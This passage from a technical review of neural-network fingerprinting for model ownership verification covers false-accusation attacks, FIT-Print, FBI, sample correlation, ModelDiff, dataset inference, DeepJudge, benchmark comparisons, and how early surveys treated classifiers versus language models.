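| Images | Lenient threshold | Average threshold | Strict threshold | Matching rate of the falsely accused model |
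|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94–99% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 73–94% |
| CelebA, celebrity faces | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68% |

The falsely accused model in the last row powered Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces. Liu and colleagues knew neither its design nor its training data, yet it matched at nearly twice the strict threshold. They attacked six fingerprinting and watermarking schemes. Every false claim succeeded at the average threshold, and at the strict one the attack failed against only one scheme, which used watermarking.

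The accuser's own model can be mediocre. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3% accuracy at the average threshold. Frontier stitching is even easier to abuse, because an accuser can submit images that every competent model labels correctly.

The attack assumes that the accuser has data resembling the suspect's training data. Liu and colleagues note that this may protect models trained on rare or private collections, such as unusual medical images. Assuming a timestamp makes the attack harder than it would probably be in practice, since they knew of no existing model with one. Without a timestamp, an accuser can design probes for the very model in dispute.

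They also suggest remedies. The judge could train several independent models in secret and reject any set of probes that all of them match. Alternatively, the judge could create the probes, which suits fingerprints particularly well because, unlike watermarks, they can be created after the model is released. The owner would register only the finished model at release, and the judge would extract probes from it only if a dispute arose, so the accuser would not choose them.

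Wrongful accusations can also happen without dishonesty. *Holmes* (2025) describes how dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data, tends to flag independently trained models whose training data is similar. False claims can also be made about language models. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates one against HuRef, a language model fingerprint that depends partly on chosen input tokens. Specially crafted tokens made the unrelated models Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B look closely related, without any change to either model.

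### Fixing the expected answers in advance

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the attack to methods that compare two models' responses without looking for mistakes. The dishonest accuser chooses unusually easy images, on which every good model is confident and correct, so that independent models respond alike. They tried this on ModelDiff, which compares how models' outputs change between pairs of inputs. On photographs of dog breeds, the distance between the source model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for genuine derivatives. The attack worked less well against another method, Zest, where independent models remained somewhat further from the source model than derivatives did.

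Shao and colleagues trace the weakness to the accuser's freedom in choosing what counts as a match. Their remedy is for the owner to choose a target before any dispute. The target is a 256-bit string, which in their main tests represents a 16-by-16 picture of a file and a pen. The owner alters a set of images until the source model's responses to them encode that string, then registers the model, the images and the string with a trusted third party.

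In one version, FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from a pair of images, one original and one altered. The verifier computes the cosine similarity of the model's two outputs and sets the bit to +1 if it is above 0.924 and −1 if it is below. The other version, FIT-LIME, divides an image into 256 rectangles and derives one bit from each, based on how hiding that rectangle affects the model's uncertainty.

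The verifier then counts the share of wrong bits, the bit error rate. Suppose that an unrelated model gets each of k bits right by chance, with probability 1/2. The probability that it gets at most a share τ of them wrong is

Σ C(k, d) / 2ᵏ, summed over d from 0 to τk, rounded down

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose d bits out of k. Shao and colleagues require this probability to be at most one in a billion. For 256 bits that gives τ = 0.316, so a suspect may get up to 80 bits wrong and still count as a match.

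The tests of both versions used four source models, one for each pairing of two architectures with two photo collections, one of flowers and one of dogs. Both versions recognised all 48 derivatives, including all eight extracted copies, and neither flagged any of the 144 independent models. The highest error rate of any derivative was 0.227. In the same tests, IPGuard recognised half of the extracted copies and wrongly flagged 30.6% of the independent models.

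The derivatives included 12 networks retrained on a different set of labels. FIT-ModelDiff can test these because it compares a suspect's outputs with one another, not with the source model's outputs.

However, the test of uniqueness was fairly easy. For each source model, the independent models were the derivatives of the other three sources, and none of those three had both the same architecture and the same training data as the source. Models that share both are the hardest to recognize as independent.

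Shao and colleagues also simulated an accuser who knows the method and optimises the images on independent models as well. The error rates of the independent models the accuser was trying to implicate barely changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but the one-in-a-billion figure covers only random guessing, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method resists false claims.

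In the paper's own tests, the bits weren't always random. When the suspect model returned only its top label, independent models got an average of 37% of the bits wrong with FIT-ModelDiff, where chance would give 50%. That average is uncomfortably close to the 31.6% threshold, though the method still correctly classified every model it could test. In this setting, it can't test networks with a different list of labels. The scheme also depends on a trusted registry, which doesn't yet exist.

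A small case study applied the method to two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The error rates were between 0 and 0.188, below the applicable threshold of 0.227. This shows that a search over text can produce the target string, but the study tested no derivatives or independent models, so it didn't measure robustness or uniqueness. The method also read the models' logits for every token, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Zhao et al. (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, expect perturbation-based fingerprints to have difficulty with the output spaces of language models.

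## Fingerprints from ordinary inputs, response patterns and internal activations

The fingerprints described so far depend on images that the owner has altered, and a copier can interfere with such images. The copier's service might reject inputs suspiciously close to the decision boundary, or compress every image before classifying it, which can erase a small alteration. The copier can also use adversarial training, which teaches a model to label altered images correctly. Several groups therefore looked for signs of copying in a model's answers to ordinary images, in the way its answers relate to one another, and in its internal activations.

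### Ordinary images on which good models differ

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) uses unaltered photographs but favours difficult ones. Easy images do little to distinguish models, because good models agree on them. If an image is too hard, however, the source model's prediction is close to random, and even a slightly modified copy may give a different one.

Maho and colleagues collected 35 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and produced 1,046 variants of them. Some variants had different weights, for example after pruning or fine-tuning. Others kept the weights but processed the input first, for example by compressing the image. One such change, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image several times and combines the resulting labels. They kept a variant only if it lost less than 15% of the original model's accuracy.

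The task is easy if the suspect is one of the models the owner has on file. The owner sends the suspect the image expected to rule out the most candidates, discards every model whose answer differs from the suspect's, and repeats. When this succeeded, confirming or rejecting a suspected original took at most three images, and usually one. Working out which of the 35 originals a suspect came from took up to five images.

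A variant that the owner has never seen won't match any stored list of answers exactly, so the owner has to measure how strongly its answers depend on the source model's. For each image, let Y record whether the source model is right and Z whether the suspect is right. The mutual information of Y and Z measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(Y, Z) = Σ P(y, z) log [P(y, z) / (P(y) P(z))]

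The sum runs over the four combinations of right and wrong, and each P is a share of the images sent. The distance between the models is then

D = 1 − I(Y, Z) / min{H(Y), H(Z)}

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each record is on its own. D is 0 for an exact copy and 1 for a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the source model's.

Suppose the source model is right on 30 of 100 images and wrong on the other 70. A pruned copy is right on 28 of the 30 and 5 of the 70, which gives D = 0.38. An independent model is right on 24 of the 30 and 35 of the 70. It is also more accurate on the images that the source model got right, but the link is much weaker, so D is 0.93.

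The calculation ignores which wrong label a model gives. This discards some evidence, because two models are more likely to be related if they give the same unusual wrong label than if they only misclassify the same image.

Maho and colleagues set the threshold on D so that it flagged 5% of unrelated models. The table shows the share of derivatives they recognised at that threshold.

| Images sent | 100 images | 200 images |
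|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% that the source model gets right, 70% that it gets wrong | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Those on which known models disagree most | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| IPGuard's altered images | 66.9% | 72.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to IPGuard, because Maho and colleagues generated IPGuard's probes with a faster attack than the ones Cao and colleagues used. IPGuard did worst on randomised smoothing, which blurs the boundary its probes rely on. The method based on ordinary images recognised at least 85% of the derivatives for every type of change.

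More detailed answers didn't help with unseen variants. With the mixture of 30% right and 70% wrong, reaching 95% took 160 images when the suspect returned only its top label, but 250 when it returned its top five. Maho and colleagues explain that longer answers leave more probabilities to estimate from the same number of images.

All 35 original models had the same training data, which makes this a reasonably demanding test of uniqueness. The test of robustness is narrower because Maho and colleagues assume that the copier lacks the data, skill or computing power to train a model from scratch, which rules out model extraction. Their method also needs a source model that makes mistakes, so it can't handle a classifier with almost perfect accuracy.

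### How a model's answers relate to one another

Label matching fails when someone copies a model and retrains it for a new task. One solution is to measure how similar each model's answers to different inputs are to one another, then compare those similarities between the two models.

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, call their version of this sample correlation. If the source model gives two images similar outputs, a copy probably will too. The owner sends n images to each model and records the probabilities that it returns for every label. For images i and j with outputs oᵢ and oⱼ, the similarity is the cosine of the two outputs:

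Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖)

This gives an n-by-n matrix for each model. The distance between the two models is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries.

The following invented example has three images, A, B and C, and three labels.

| | Source model | Copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Output for B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
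| Output for C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Similarity of A and B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of A and C | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Similarity of B and C | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| **Distance from the source model** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The source model and the copy both treat A and B as alike, while the independent model pairs B with C. Each similarity appears twice in the matrix, and the three diagonal entries are always 1. The copy's distance is therefore 2 × (0 + 0.20 + 0.26) / 9, or about 0.10. A threshold of 0.2 would flag the copy and clear the independent model. If the copier reordered the three labels, the similarities would not change, but a test that matches labels would fail.

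The owner has to set the threshold using known models. Guan and colleagues suggest setting it halfway between the average distance for independent models and the average distance for extracted copies that have also had adversarial training. They leave finding the best threshold to future work.

The choice of images matters here too. One version uses photographs that the source model and several extracted copies all misclassify. The other needs no extra models and uses CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph onto another to make an image that is harder to classify. Preparing a fingerprint with CutMix took 4.45 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about seven hours for conferrable examples.

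| AUC on CIFAR-10 | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Sample correlation, misclassified images | Sample correlation, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extracted from labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extracted, then adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Sample correlation also reached an AUC of 1.00 on models retrained for other tasks. With unselected photographs, the AUC for copies extracted from labels fell to 0.88. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same matrix and distance to face recognition.

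If the suspect model returns only a label, the owner can substitute artificial probabilities that put most of the weight on that label. This worked in most of the tests but failed completely on models that had been fine-tuned in all layers for a new task. The AUC there was 0.0, meaning that every independent model looked more like the source model than any of these derivatives did.

*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier compared a model's outputs within pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary image and an adversarial version of it. The search for adversarial versions favours those that change the source model's output a lot and produce outputs that differ from one another. For each model, the owner lists the distances between the two outputs in each pair. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their lists.

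Suppose the source model's distances on three pairs are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. A copy with distances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 has a similarity of 0.99, because its distances are large and small on the same pairs as the source model's. An independent model with distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 has a similarity of 0.43. Li and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the highest similarity found among reference models, which resemble the source model but don't derive from it.

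ModelDiff was tested on 144 pairs of related models. A result counted as correct if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs used for comparison. ModelDiff was correct on 132 pairs, or 91.7%. It failed on all 12 extracted copies, which had a different architecture from their source models.

Li and colleagues also compared weights by counting the layers that were exactly identical. The method was correct for only 21.2% of the pairs it could compare, because fine-tuning or pruning a whole network changes nearly every layer a little. This result is not evidence against weight comparison methods that allow small differences.

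To try ModelDiff on models in use, Li and colleagues searched 20,000 Android apps and found 35 models that accepted suitable images. They compared these with MobileNet-V2, a popular public model. Those with "MobileNet" in their names tended to be the most similar to it. This is encouraging, but nobody knew for certain where the 35 models came from, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the method was wrong.

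### Testing for the owner's training data

Even an extracted copy has learned indirectly from the source model's training data. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) looks for traces of that data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from its training examples, so these should lie further from the boundary than new images of the same kind.

The effect is too weak to be useful for a single image. Maini and colleagues show this for a simple linear classifier whose inputs contain many features of pure noise. With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise features, a guess about whether one example was in the training set is right only slightly more than half the time, while a test that combines all the examples is almost always right.

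The owner of an image classifier starts with private images from the training set and an equal number of public images that the source model never saw. The owner then measures how far each image is from the suspect model's decision boundary. With access to the weights, the owner can use gradient descent to find the smallest change to the image that produces each of the other labels. With only labels, the owner uses Blind Walk, which adds more and more noise in one random direction until the label changes. Repeating this in 30 directions gives 30 distances per image.

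The owner trains a small neural network on the source model's distances to turn each set of 30 distances into a score. Lower scores indicate that an image looks like training data. The owner then compares the scores of the private and public images with a one-sided t-test. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the suspect model treated both groups alike. If it is below a chosen level, such as 0.01, the owner concludes that the suspect learned from the private data. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

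The table gives the p-values for Blind Walk with ten private images, most of them to the nearest power of ten.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extracted using labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Extracted using probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Distilled using only synthetic images | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Trained from scratch on the owner's data, with another architecture | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
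| Trained on separate data | 0.675 | 1 |

Ten images were too few to recognise extracted copies on CIFAR-100, but fewer than 50 were enough for a p-value of 0.01 in most cases tested. Every step of every walk is a query, so testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries. The owner also has to reveal the private images to the service under test.

The model in the second-to-last row of the table was trained without the source model, its weights or its answers, so it counts as independent in the sense used here. Dataset inference still flags it strongly because, unlike the other tests, this one detects shared training data rather than copied weights.

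That result is useful if the data were private and somebody stole them. If both developers lawfully used the same public collection, the same p-value would not be evidence of copying. The independent model in the last row had separate training data, so these experiments don't show how often the test would flag an honest developer whose data overlapped with the owner's. The false matches that *Holmes* describes suggest that such false accusations are a real risk.

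### Combining several distances, including internal ones

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, argue that no single measure can cover every kind of copying. Their system, DeepJudge, calculates up to six distances between the source and suspect models and combines them by vote.

Two of the distances require only the suspect's outputs. The robustness distance, which requires only labels, is the difference between the two models' accuracy on adversarial examples made for the source model. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares the probabilities the models assign to each label.

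The other four distances need access to the suspect's internal activations. For a single neuron, DeepJudge measures the average difference between its outputs in the two models and counts how often it is active in one model but not in the other. The other two distances apply the same ideas to a whole layer. For these tests, the owner creates one altered image per neuron to push that neuron's output above its highest value on the training data. These extreme inputs make differences between unrelated networks easier to see.

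Chen and colleagues set a threshold for each distance using independently trained models. They use a t-test to estimate a lower bound, at 99% confidence, on the distances these models produce. They then multiply the bound by 0.9 for output distances and by 0.6 for internal ones, which makes a false match less likely. The suspect counts as a copy if more than half of the available distances fall below their thresholds.

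The table shows average results for two of the six distances on CIFAR-10.

| Suspect model | Robustness distance | Neuron activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 60% of weights pruned | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| Independent, same training data | 0.92 | 10.94 |
| Independent, other training data | 0.93 | 11.09 |
| **Threshold** | 0.82 | 6.14 |

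All six distances perfectly separated the fine-tuned and pruned copies from the independent models. This was a hard test of uniqueness because the independent models shared the source model's architecture, and half also shared its training data. However, Chen and colleagues set the thresholds using the same independent models they then tested, so the error rates are lower than an owner could expect in practice.

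Chen and colleagues used the two output distances to test for extraction. DeepJudge flagged a CIFAR-10 copy that was 74.4% accurate, although the copy's robustness distance of 0.72 was close to the threshold. It missed copies made by another attack, but those were only about 40% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the source model. Chen and colleagues reasonably regard them as failed copies.

The internal distances are most useful when a copier tries to avoid detection. Adversarial training pushed a copy's robustness distance (0.94) and Jensen–Shannon distance above their thresholds, and reduced its accuracy by about ten percentage points. All four internal distances remained low, so DeepJudge still flagged the copy by four votes to two. When Chen and colleagues retrained a copy to recognise house numbers, the output distances no longer applied, but the internal ones still identified the copy.

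These advantages depend on being able to inspect the suspect model. Comparing individual neurons also requires the two networks to have corresponding layers, which they no longer have if a copier extracts the model into a different architecture. Comparisons of weights and activations are still widely used in work on language models, many of which are published with their weights.

### A simple baseline and easy benchmarks

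*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these methods under the same conditions. It divides every method into three choices: which inputs to send, how to represent the answers, and how to decide whether two representations match.

The inputs can be random, adversarial or misclassified images, or many small variations on a few images. The representation can be the raw answers, comparisons within pairs, or comparisons among all the answers. The decision can use a distance threshold or a trained classifier. IPGuard, for example, combines adversarial images with raw labels and a matching rate, whereas sample correlation compares all the answers with one another.

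Godinot and colleagues treated these choices separately and recombined the parts of four existing methods into about 100 new ones. Many were worse than the originals, but some were better. For example, starting IPGuard's search from images that the source model misclassifies raised the share of derivatives it recognised by ten percentage points.

Godinot and colleagues also introduced a baseline that needs no search, the Anna Karenina Heuristic. The owner collects ordinary images that the source model gets wrong, sends them to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the same wrong label. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, because each model likewise makes its own mistakes.

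An exact copy always matches. For any other model, let α be the source model's accuracy, α′ the suspect's accuracy, and δ the share of all images on which they disagree. On the images that the source model gets wrong, the share on which they disagree is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Suppose the source model and the suspect are each 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of images. When they disagree on an image that the source model gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so this happens on at most 10% of images. The remaining disagreements, on at least 5% of images, must be on images that the source model gets wrong. Since the source model is wrong on only 10% of images, the two models disagree on at least half of its mistakes, compared with 15% of all images.

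The table shows the share of derivatives that each method recognised with 100 queries, at a threshold that flagged no more than 5% of unrelated models.

| Type of copy | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Sample correlation | Random images | Misclassified images (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
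| Extracted from probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Extracted from labels | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Extracted from labels, with adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The baseline comes close to the best method in most rows and far exceeds the two adversarial methods on extracted copies. This fits Lukas and colleagues' reasoning about inherited mistakes. It also means that much of the success reported for more elaborate methods came from easy tests, since even random images were enough to recognise every fine-tuned copy.

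The benchmarks differ in difficulty too. Godinot and colleagues compared two collections of models, one built by Li and colleagues for ModelDiff and the other by Guan and colleagues for sample correlation. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two disagreed on inputs that the source model misclassified. This measure separated copies from unrelated models well in Guan and colleagues' collection, which suits a method that uses misclassified images. In the ModelDiff collection, the two groups overlapped considerably.

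This probably explains why adversarial training appears to make extracted copies easier to recognise in the final rows of the table. Only Guan and colleagues' collection includes such copies, so those scores come from the easier benchmark. The same factor helps explain why sample correlation recognised only 59% of copies extracted from labels here, after a perfect AUC in its original tests.

Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and ModelDiff and sample correlation got worse between 100 and 400. Zest needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries, which a service could easily notice.

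Le Merrer is also an author of the method based on ordinary images, so the group had some stake in showing that natural images work well. But the baseline is simple enough for others to check, and the group published its code. The 5% false positive rate is a more serious limitation. Recognising 46% of copies extracted from labels at that rate is too weak a basis for an accusation, and only sample correlation did better.

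## What the early surveys covered and what they assumed

Surveys of model protection began to appear in 2020, before researchers had published many of the classifier fingerprints described so far. Most treat fingerprinting as a minor branch of watermarking. Their definitions also reflect what researchers then assumed about a model's inputs and answers, and not all of those assumptions hold for language models.

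### Six attributes and four fingerprints

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models*, offered what they called the first taxonomy of the field. They describe every protection method by six attributes:

- Scenario: whether the verifier can see the weights or only the answers.
- Mechanism: how the method identifies the model.
- Capacity: whether a mark can only be present or absent, or can carry a longer message such as a signature.
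- Type: whether the method detects copying afterwards or locks the model against unauthorised use.
- Function: whether the aim is to prove ownership, manage licensed users or detect tampering.
- Target models: the tasks for which the method works.

Several of these attributes suit watermarks better than fingerprints. An ordinary fingerprint carries no message, because the owner puts nothing into the model, and it cannot lock the model.

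Xue and colleagues list fingerprints under mechanism, as one of three kinds. The other two are watermarks, either marks in the weights or trained-in responses, which they call backdoors. The two-paragraph subsection on fingerprints describes frontier stitching, conferrable examples, IPGuard and AFA (adversarial fingerprinting authentication). Frontier stitching is an odd choice because, as they note, it alters the model.

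AFA also uses adversarial examples and counts matching labels. The model's owner needs some derivatives to set the threshold, and imitates them with little computation by switching off random units in the source model instead of training new networks. The threshold is half the average matching rate of these imitations. Xue and colleagues object that two different models may respond alike to adversarial examples, which is the problem of uniqueness, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

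Xue and colleagues also use "fingerprint" for a mark implanted in the model. In DeepMarks, a scheme they cover in their discussion of attacks, the owner writes a different code into the weights of each customer's copy so that the owner can tell who leaked a copy.

The early surveys state that most protection methods are for classification models. The exceptions they list are two watermarks for image-processing networks and one for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. All four fingerprinting methods they cover are for classifiers.

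### A watermark study that barely mentions fingerprints

Later authors often cite *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) alongside the surveys of fingerprinting, but it is an experimental test of eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it removed the watermark and lowered the copied model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points. One combination of attacks removed all eleven watermarks. The attacker took a network trained on other images, trained it further on the source model's answers, and softened the labels so that the wrong classes looked slightly more likely.

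The survey mentions fingerprints twice. It reclassifies DeepMarks as a watermark in a footnote, because the method modifies the model, and it notes near the end that some fingerprinting schemes show promising results. It correctly includes frontier stitching among its eleven watermarks.

The study's method for setting thresholds is still useful for fingerprinting. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues found no general method in the papers they examined, so for each scheme they generated 100 random keys and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They then chose a threshold that an unmarked model should pass only 5% of the time.

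The threshold for frontier stitching, in the least favourable settings, was 53% of the key inputs on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. Le Merrer and colleagues had assumed that an unrelated model has an even chance on each input, which puts the threshold at about 59%, too lenient for ImageNet. A fingerprint threshold derived from an assumption about chance could also be too lenient.

Other surveys from these years devoted little more space to fingerprinting. According to the larger survey that followed, Regazzoni and colleagues (2021) reviewed 13 works in all, and a survey by Boenisch included only two works based on fingerprinting. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) covers fingerprinting alongside watermarking, restrictions on model access, and attacks. It cites AFA and conferrable examples.

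### The first full treatment

That larger survey, *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers more than 190 works and has a section on "non-invasive solutions", meaning fingerprints in the narrow sense. It reclassifies frontier stitching as a watermark. Sun and colleagues remark that most of the works Xue and colleagues called fingerprinting are watermarks under the later survey's definition. That is hard to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' two-paragraph subsection, since the later survey still classifies three of its four methods as fingerprints. The remark makes more sense if Sun and colleagues were also counting codes for individual customers, as in DeepMarks.

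Sun and colleagues describe a fingerprint as a pair: a set of test cases, here called probes, and a metric that turns a model's behaviour on them into something comparable. Write K for the pair and sim for the similarity of two models under it. The owner looks for the K that minimises

Σ sim(source, independent model) − λ Σ sim(source, derivative)

The first sum runs over known independent models and the second over known derivatives. The number λ sets how much weight the owner gives to recognising derivatives relative to clearing independent models. The metric is the matching rate in IPGuard and the distance between two similarity matrices in sample correlation. The framework does not require the model to be a classifier.

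The survey distinguishes two ways to make the decision in the final step. Most methods compare the similarity with a threshold. Others train a second model, a meta-classifier, to judge whether a set of responses came from a derivative.

Sun and colleagues doubt that fingerprints suit individual developers. Anyone who holds the source model can extract a fingerprint from it, so a match does not show who owns the model. They would leave the method to public authorities that audit and compare models. Their performance table lists 12 fingerprinting methods with published code and gives all of them the top grade for preserving the model's accuracy. It has no robustness grades for these methods, since there was no common test in 2023 to take them from.

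### MetaV and the trained judge

MetaV (2022) is the clearest example of a meta-classifier. The owner creates derivatives by pruning, fine-tuning and distilling the source model at various strengths. The independent models are small networks that the owner trains on the same data, public pretrained models that the owner fine-tunes on that data, and unrelated public models.

The owner then trains the probes together with a verifier, which takes a model's outputs on all the probes and returns a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probes and the verifier's weights so that the score is high for the source model and its derivatives and low for independent models. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trained probes, feeds its outputs to the verifier and compares the score with a threshold.

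Because the verifier learns what to look for, the outputs need not be labels. Suppose a model predicts a single number, such as the dose of a drug. On two probes the source model returns 0.9 and 0.2, a fine-tuned copy returns 0.8 and 0.3, and an independent model returns 0.4 and 0.7. An invented verifier could compute

V = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = 10 × (first output − second output − 0.1)

This gives about 0.998 for the source model, 0.98 for the copy and 0.02 for the independent model. The verifier recognises the copy even though none of the copy's outputs equals the source model's.

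MetaV is limited by its supply of training examples, since each example is an entire model. In their paper on LiteGuard, Yang and colleagues report that MetaV generalises poorly when the owner has few derivatives and independent models to train on. A likely reason is that a single verifier reading every output at once can overfit a small collection of models. LiteGuard instead gives each probe its own small verifier. For future work, Yang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which small groups of probes share a verifier.

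Sun and colleagues call MetaV "task-agnostic", and the drug example shows why, but the method as they describe it needs numerical outputs that the verifier can read and inputs that training can adjust gradually. A service that accepts a typed prompt and returns a paragraph doesn't provide such outputs or accept such inputs.

### Did any of the fingerprints target text?

The survey's table lists 27 fingerprints. Four compare weights or training records. The other 23 compare behaviour, and the table gives the purpose of each.

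| Target | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, to establish ownership | 13 | IPGuard, conferrable examples, DeepJudge |
| Classifiers, to detect tampering or changed function | 3 | PublicCheck |
| Any task | 2 | MetaV, TAFA |
| Image generators | 2 | GAN-FP, FPNet |
| Encoders trained without labels | 1 | SSL-DI |
| Networks that can stop early on easy inputs | 1 | Dong and colleagues' method |
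| Models adapted from a "teacher" | 1 | TeacherFP |
| Text generators | 0 | |

Sixteen of the 23 methods are for classifiers and none is specifically for text generation, so the two general methods are the only candidates for it. TAFA, like MetaV, avoids labels, but it gets its probes from the source model's first layer. In many networks, that layer's units output zero unless their input is positive, so each input switches some units on and leaves others off. The owner starts from a random input and changes it as much as possible without switching any unit on or off. The result lies at the edge of a region whose shape depends on the source model's weights.

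Finding that edge is easy because the conditions are linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. It also requires an input that can change by any small amount, which is at least approximately true of pixels but not of words.

The survey does cover text elsewhere, under watermarks. One scheme implants marks in machine translation systems, and another protects collections of program code by planting examples that mark any model trained on them. The survey groups machine translation with classification, which is defensible for predicting a single token but not for producing a whole translation.

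Sun and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty. They write that most methods for making probes rely on adversarial examples and decision boundaries, which do not explicitly exist in regression or generative tasks.

### What the surveys took for granted

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues state several of the field's assumptions in their opening definitions. A classifier maps real-valued inputs to scores for K classes, and a service returns all K scores for each input. Under these definitions, the number of possible answers is fixed, the same input always gets the same scores, and an input can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

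The most visible of these assumptions is a fixed list of labels. Xue and colleagues describe a match in IPGuard as the suspect model predicting the same label as the source model. Nine of the 23 behavioural methods in Sun and colleagues' table also count identical labels. Counting identical answers is far less useful when an answer can be any sequence of tokens. Sample correlation was a partial alternative, but it still requires each answer to be a short list of probabilities or a label that can be used in place of one.

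The requirement that a model give repeatable answers is easier to overlook because hardly anyone stated it. Sun and colleagues define the matching rate by comparing one prediction from the source model with one from the suspect. Their tamper-detection methods require a rate of exactly 1, so a single changed label counts as evidence that somebody altered the model. If the service drew its answers at random, an unaltered model could fail this test.

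Both surveys consider answers that vary, but they treat the variation as interference. Xue and colleagues describe a pirate who recognises the owner's probes and alters them before they reach the model. Sun and colleagues add that a pirate's service may add noise to its inputs or smooth its outputs. A language model's answers often vary without any interference, because the service samples its tokens.

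Continuous inputs matter mainly when the owner builds the probes. Sun and colleagues describe gradient-based search as the common way to build them, and their formal definition of a network has real-valued inputs. Xue and colleagues assume the same in passing when they explain how frontier stitching adds small perturbations to an image. Methods that select ordinary images, such as dataset inference, do not need a gradient-based search. For text, the owner can use a gradient to find a direction in which to change the input, but still has to choose actual tokens.

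The remaining assumption is that models trained separately will differ in their starting weights, training method or data. Sun and colleagues say fingerprinting depends mainly on this assumption, which is reasonable when many developers train their own networks. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues priced a complete ImageNet training run at $43, for 100 hours on one rented processor. At that rate, the 20 unmarked ImageNet models they used to set thresholds would cost about $860, so an owner could afford to train a fair sample of the independent models that a test should not flag as copies.

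Shao and colleagues contrast this with language models, where the cost of pretraining has concentrated the market around a few well-known base models. Two honest developers may therefore start from the same weights.

The early surveys vary in how strongly they share this assumption. Xue and colleagues describe training as so expensive that large companies supply most models. MetaV's independent models include fine-tuned versions of public ones, and TeacherFP tries to identify which of several known teachers a student model came from, which is close to what people now ask about language models. These were exceptions in a literature that mostly tested separate training runs on the same few collections of photographs.

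### Were the early surveys limited to classifiers?

In 2025, Shao et al. judged the early surveys' discussions of fingerprinting "generally limited to traditional classification models", citing Xue et al., Lukas, Jiang et al., and Sun et al.

This judgement is correct for Xue and colleagues. It is also correct about the models that Lukas, Jiang and colleagues covered, but it overstates their coverage of fingerprinting, which consists of a footnote and a sentence. It is least fair to Sun and colleagues, who included image generators and encoders and listed large foundation models among their nine research directions. They warned that the behavioural boundaries of such models are hard to explore and that fingerprints taken from them would come with few guarantees, but they had no method for text to include.

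### What later surveys changed

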